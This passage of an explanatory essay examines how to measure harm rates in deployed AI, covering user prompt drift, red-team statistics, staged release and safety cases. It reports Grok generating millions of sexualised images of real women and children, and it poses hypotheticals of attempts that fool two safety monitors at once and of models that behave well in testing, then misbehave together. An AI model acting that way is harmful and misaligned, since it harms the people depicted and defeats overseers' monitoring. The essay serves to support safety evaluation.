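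Ordinary users seem to adapt less. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analyses about 140,000 conversations from 7,955 WildChat users. In their data, people generally settled on a limited set of phrasings within a handful of sessions, but began to explore again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The data are observational, so the new model may not have caused the renewed exploration. If it did, prompts change most just after a release, when the developer is relying on forecasts from older logs.

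A new ability can also attract harmful requests that were previously rare or impossible. In December 2025, xAI gave Grok the ability to edit images on the social network X. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users inundated Grok with requests to sexualise photos of real women and children. Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. After xAI's founder, Elon Musk, posted a picture of himself in a bikini, Grok's output rose to nearly 600,000 images a day, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. That demand would have been hard to predict from logs collected before the launch.

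Grok later ignored many of these requests. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined some 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had generated an image. In about 3% of them, Grok still produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. The study's definition differed from the one used in the earlier estimates, so the figures don't show how far the rate fell.

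Retraining on each new batch of traffic may not keep a model under the cap. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining can settle on a model that is the best one for the traffic it brings about, but even that model may exceed the cap. Their theorem also requires a smooth, strongly convex loss, which large neural networks don't have, and traffic that changes only a little when the model does. It assumes, too, that deploying the same model twice would bring about the same data. That assumption can fail because attackers learn from one another, so an unchanged model may face more effective prompts in June than in March.

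### Average caps and worst-case searches

Many developers also search deliberately for the worst prompts. If a red team can reproduce a harmful answer, it has proved that the model can give one, even if the logs contain no such case. But the search doesn't show how often users will send such prompts. As Jones and colleagues point out, the team may find failures too rare to ever occur in practice and miss others because it tried the wrong prompts.

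A search that finds no harm is evidence of safety only if it was more likely to find harm in an unsafe model than in a safe one. In an example from Kaur, a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to provide as much evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If a campaign breaks 90% of both safe and unsafe models, its failure to break a model provides no evidence of safety.

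To learn these success rates, the developer has to try the campaign on models already known to be safe or unsafe. Kaur found that laboratories almost never report the results. The developer also has to count trials correctly. A hundred attempts by one expert count as a single trial if each attempt builds on the last.

A cap permits some harmful responses by design, and the developer can use a measured average to check whether their number is acceptable in the sampled traffic. If a single harmful response would be unacceptable, the developer needs to search for dangerous prompts, even though a failed search can't prove that none exist.

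### Safety cases and staged release

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for applying this approach to advanced AI, suggests limiting the probability of any catastrophe during a deployment, for example to 0.1%. This is far stricter than a cap of 0.001 on average harm. If the model gives a billion responses, the probability of catastrophe per response has to be below about one in a trillion. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three trillion responses without a catastrophe to check this directly.

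Clymer and colleagues propose redundancy instead, so that a disaster requires several safeguards to fail together. Suppose an AI agent attempts a dangerous action once in 10,000 tasks, and each of two monitors misses 1% of these attempts. If the failures are independent, one task in 100 million ends in disaster, and the developer can measure the three rates with far fewer than 100 million tasks. But suppose one dangerous attempt in 1,000 uses a trick that fools both monitors. These attempts alone succeed once in 10 million tasks, ten times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

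The safety case therefore has to show that such joint failures are unlikely. Clymer and colleagues suggest listing the possible causes, such as monitors trained on similar data, and ruling out each one, though they acknowledge that the list may be incomplete. They think this can work only if deployment doesn't differ too much from testing. Some difference is hard to avoid, because users may together put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did.

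To keep each change small, a developer can release a model in stages, giving it more users or more freedom one step at a time and checking the failure rate before each step. This limits the damage but can't rule it out. After a million clean responses, the rule of three still allows for about 30 harmful ones in a next stage of 10 million. Even that figure assumes the next users send similar prompts. If the first users are employees and trusted customers, attackers may not arrive until the last stage.

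Independent failures usually become more frequent before enough of them coincide to cause a disaster, so a staged release gives the developer time to notice the increase. Clymer and colleagues caution that joint failures may come without warning. For example, a group of models could behave well through every stage and misbehave together only when they judged that they could succeed. The logs from the earlier stages would contain no sign of the danger.

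Kaur's reporting template would make the statistics in a safety case easier to check. For each type of harm, the developer would state the number of independent trials, the number of failures, the effect of clustering, the upper bound, and how far the test prompts are from each part of real traffic. If a harm is too rare for any feasible test, the developer would say so and name the other evidence. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one binary harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests.

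Clymer and colleagues also recommend that auditors keep checking a safety case after release and revoke their approval if new evidence contradicts the case. When traffic depends on the model, some of that evidence can exist only after release.
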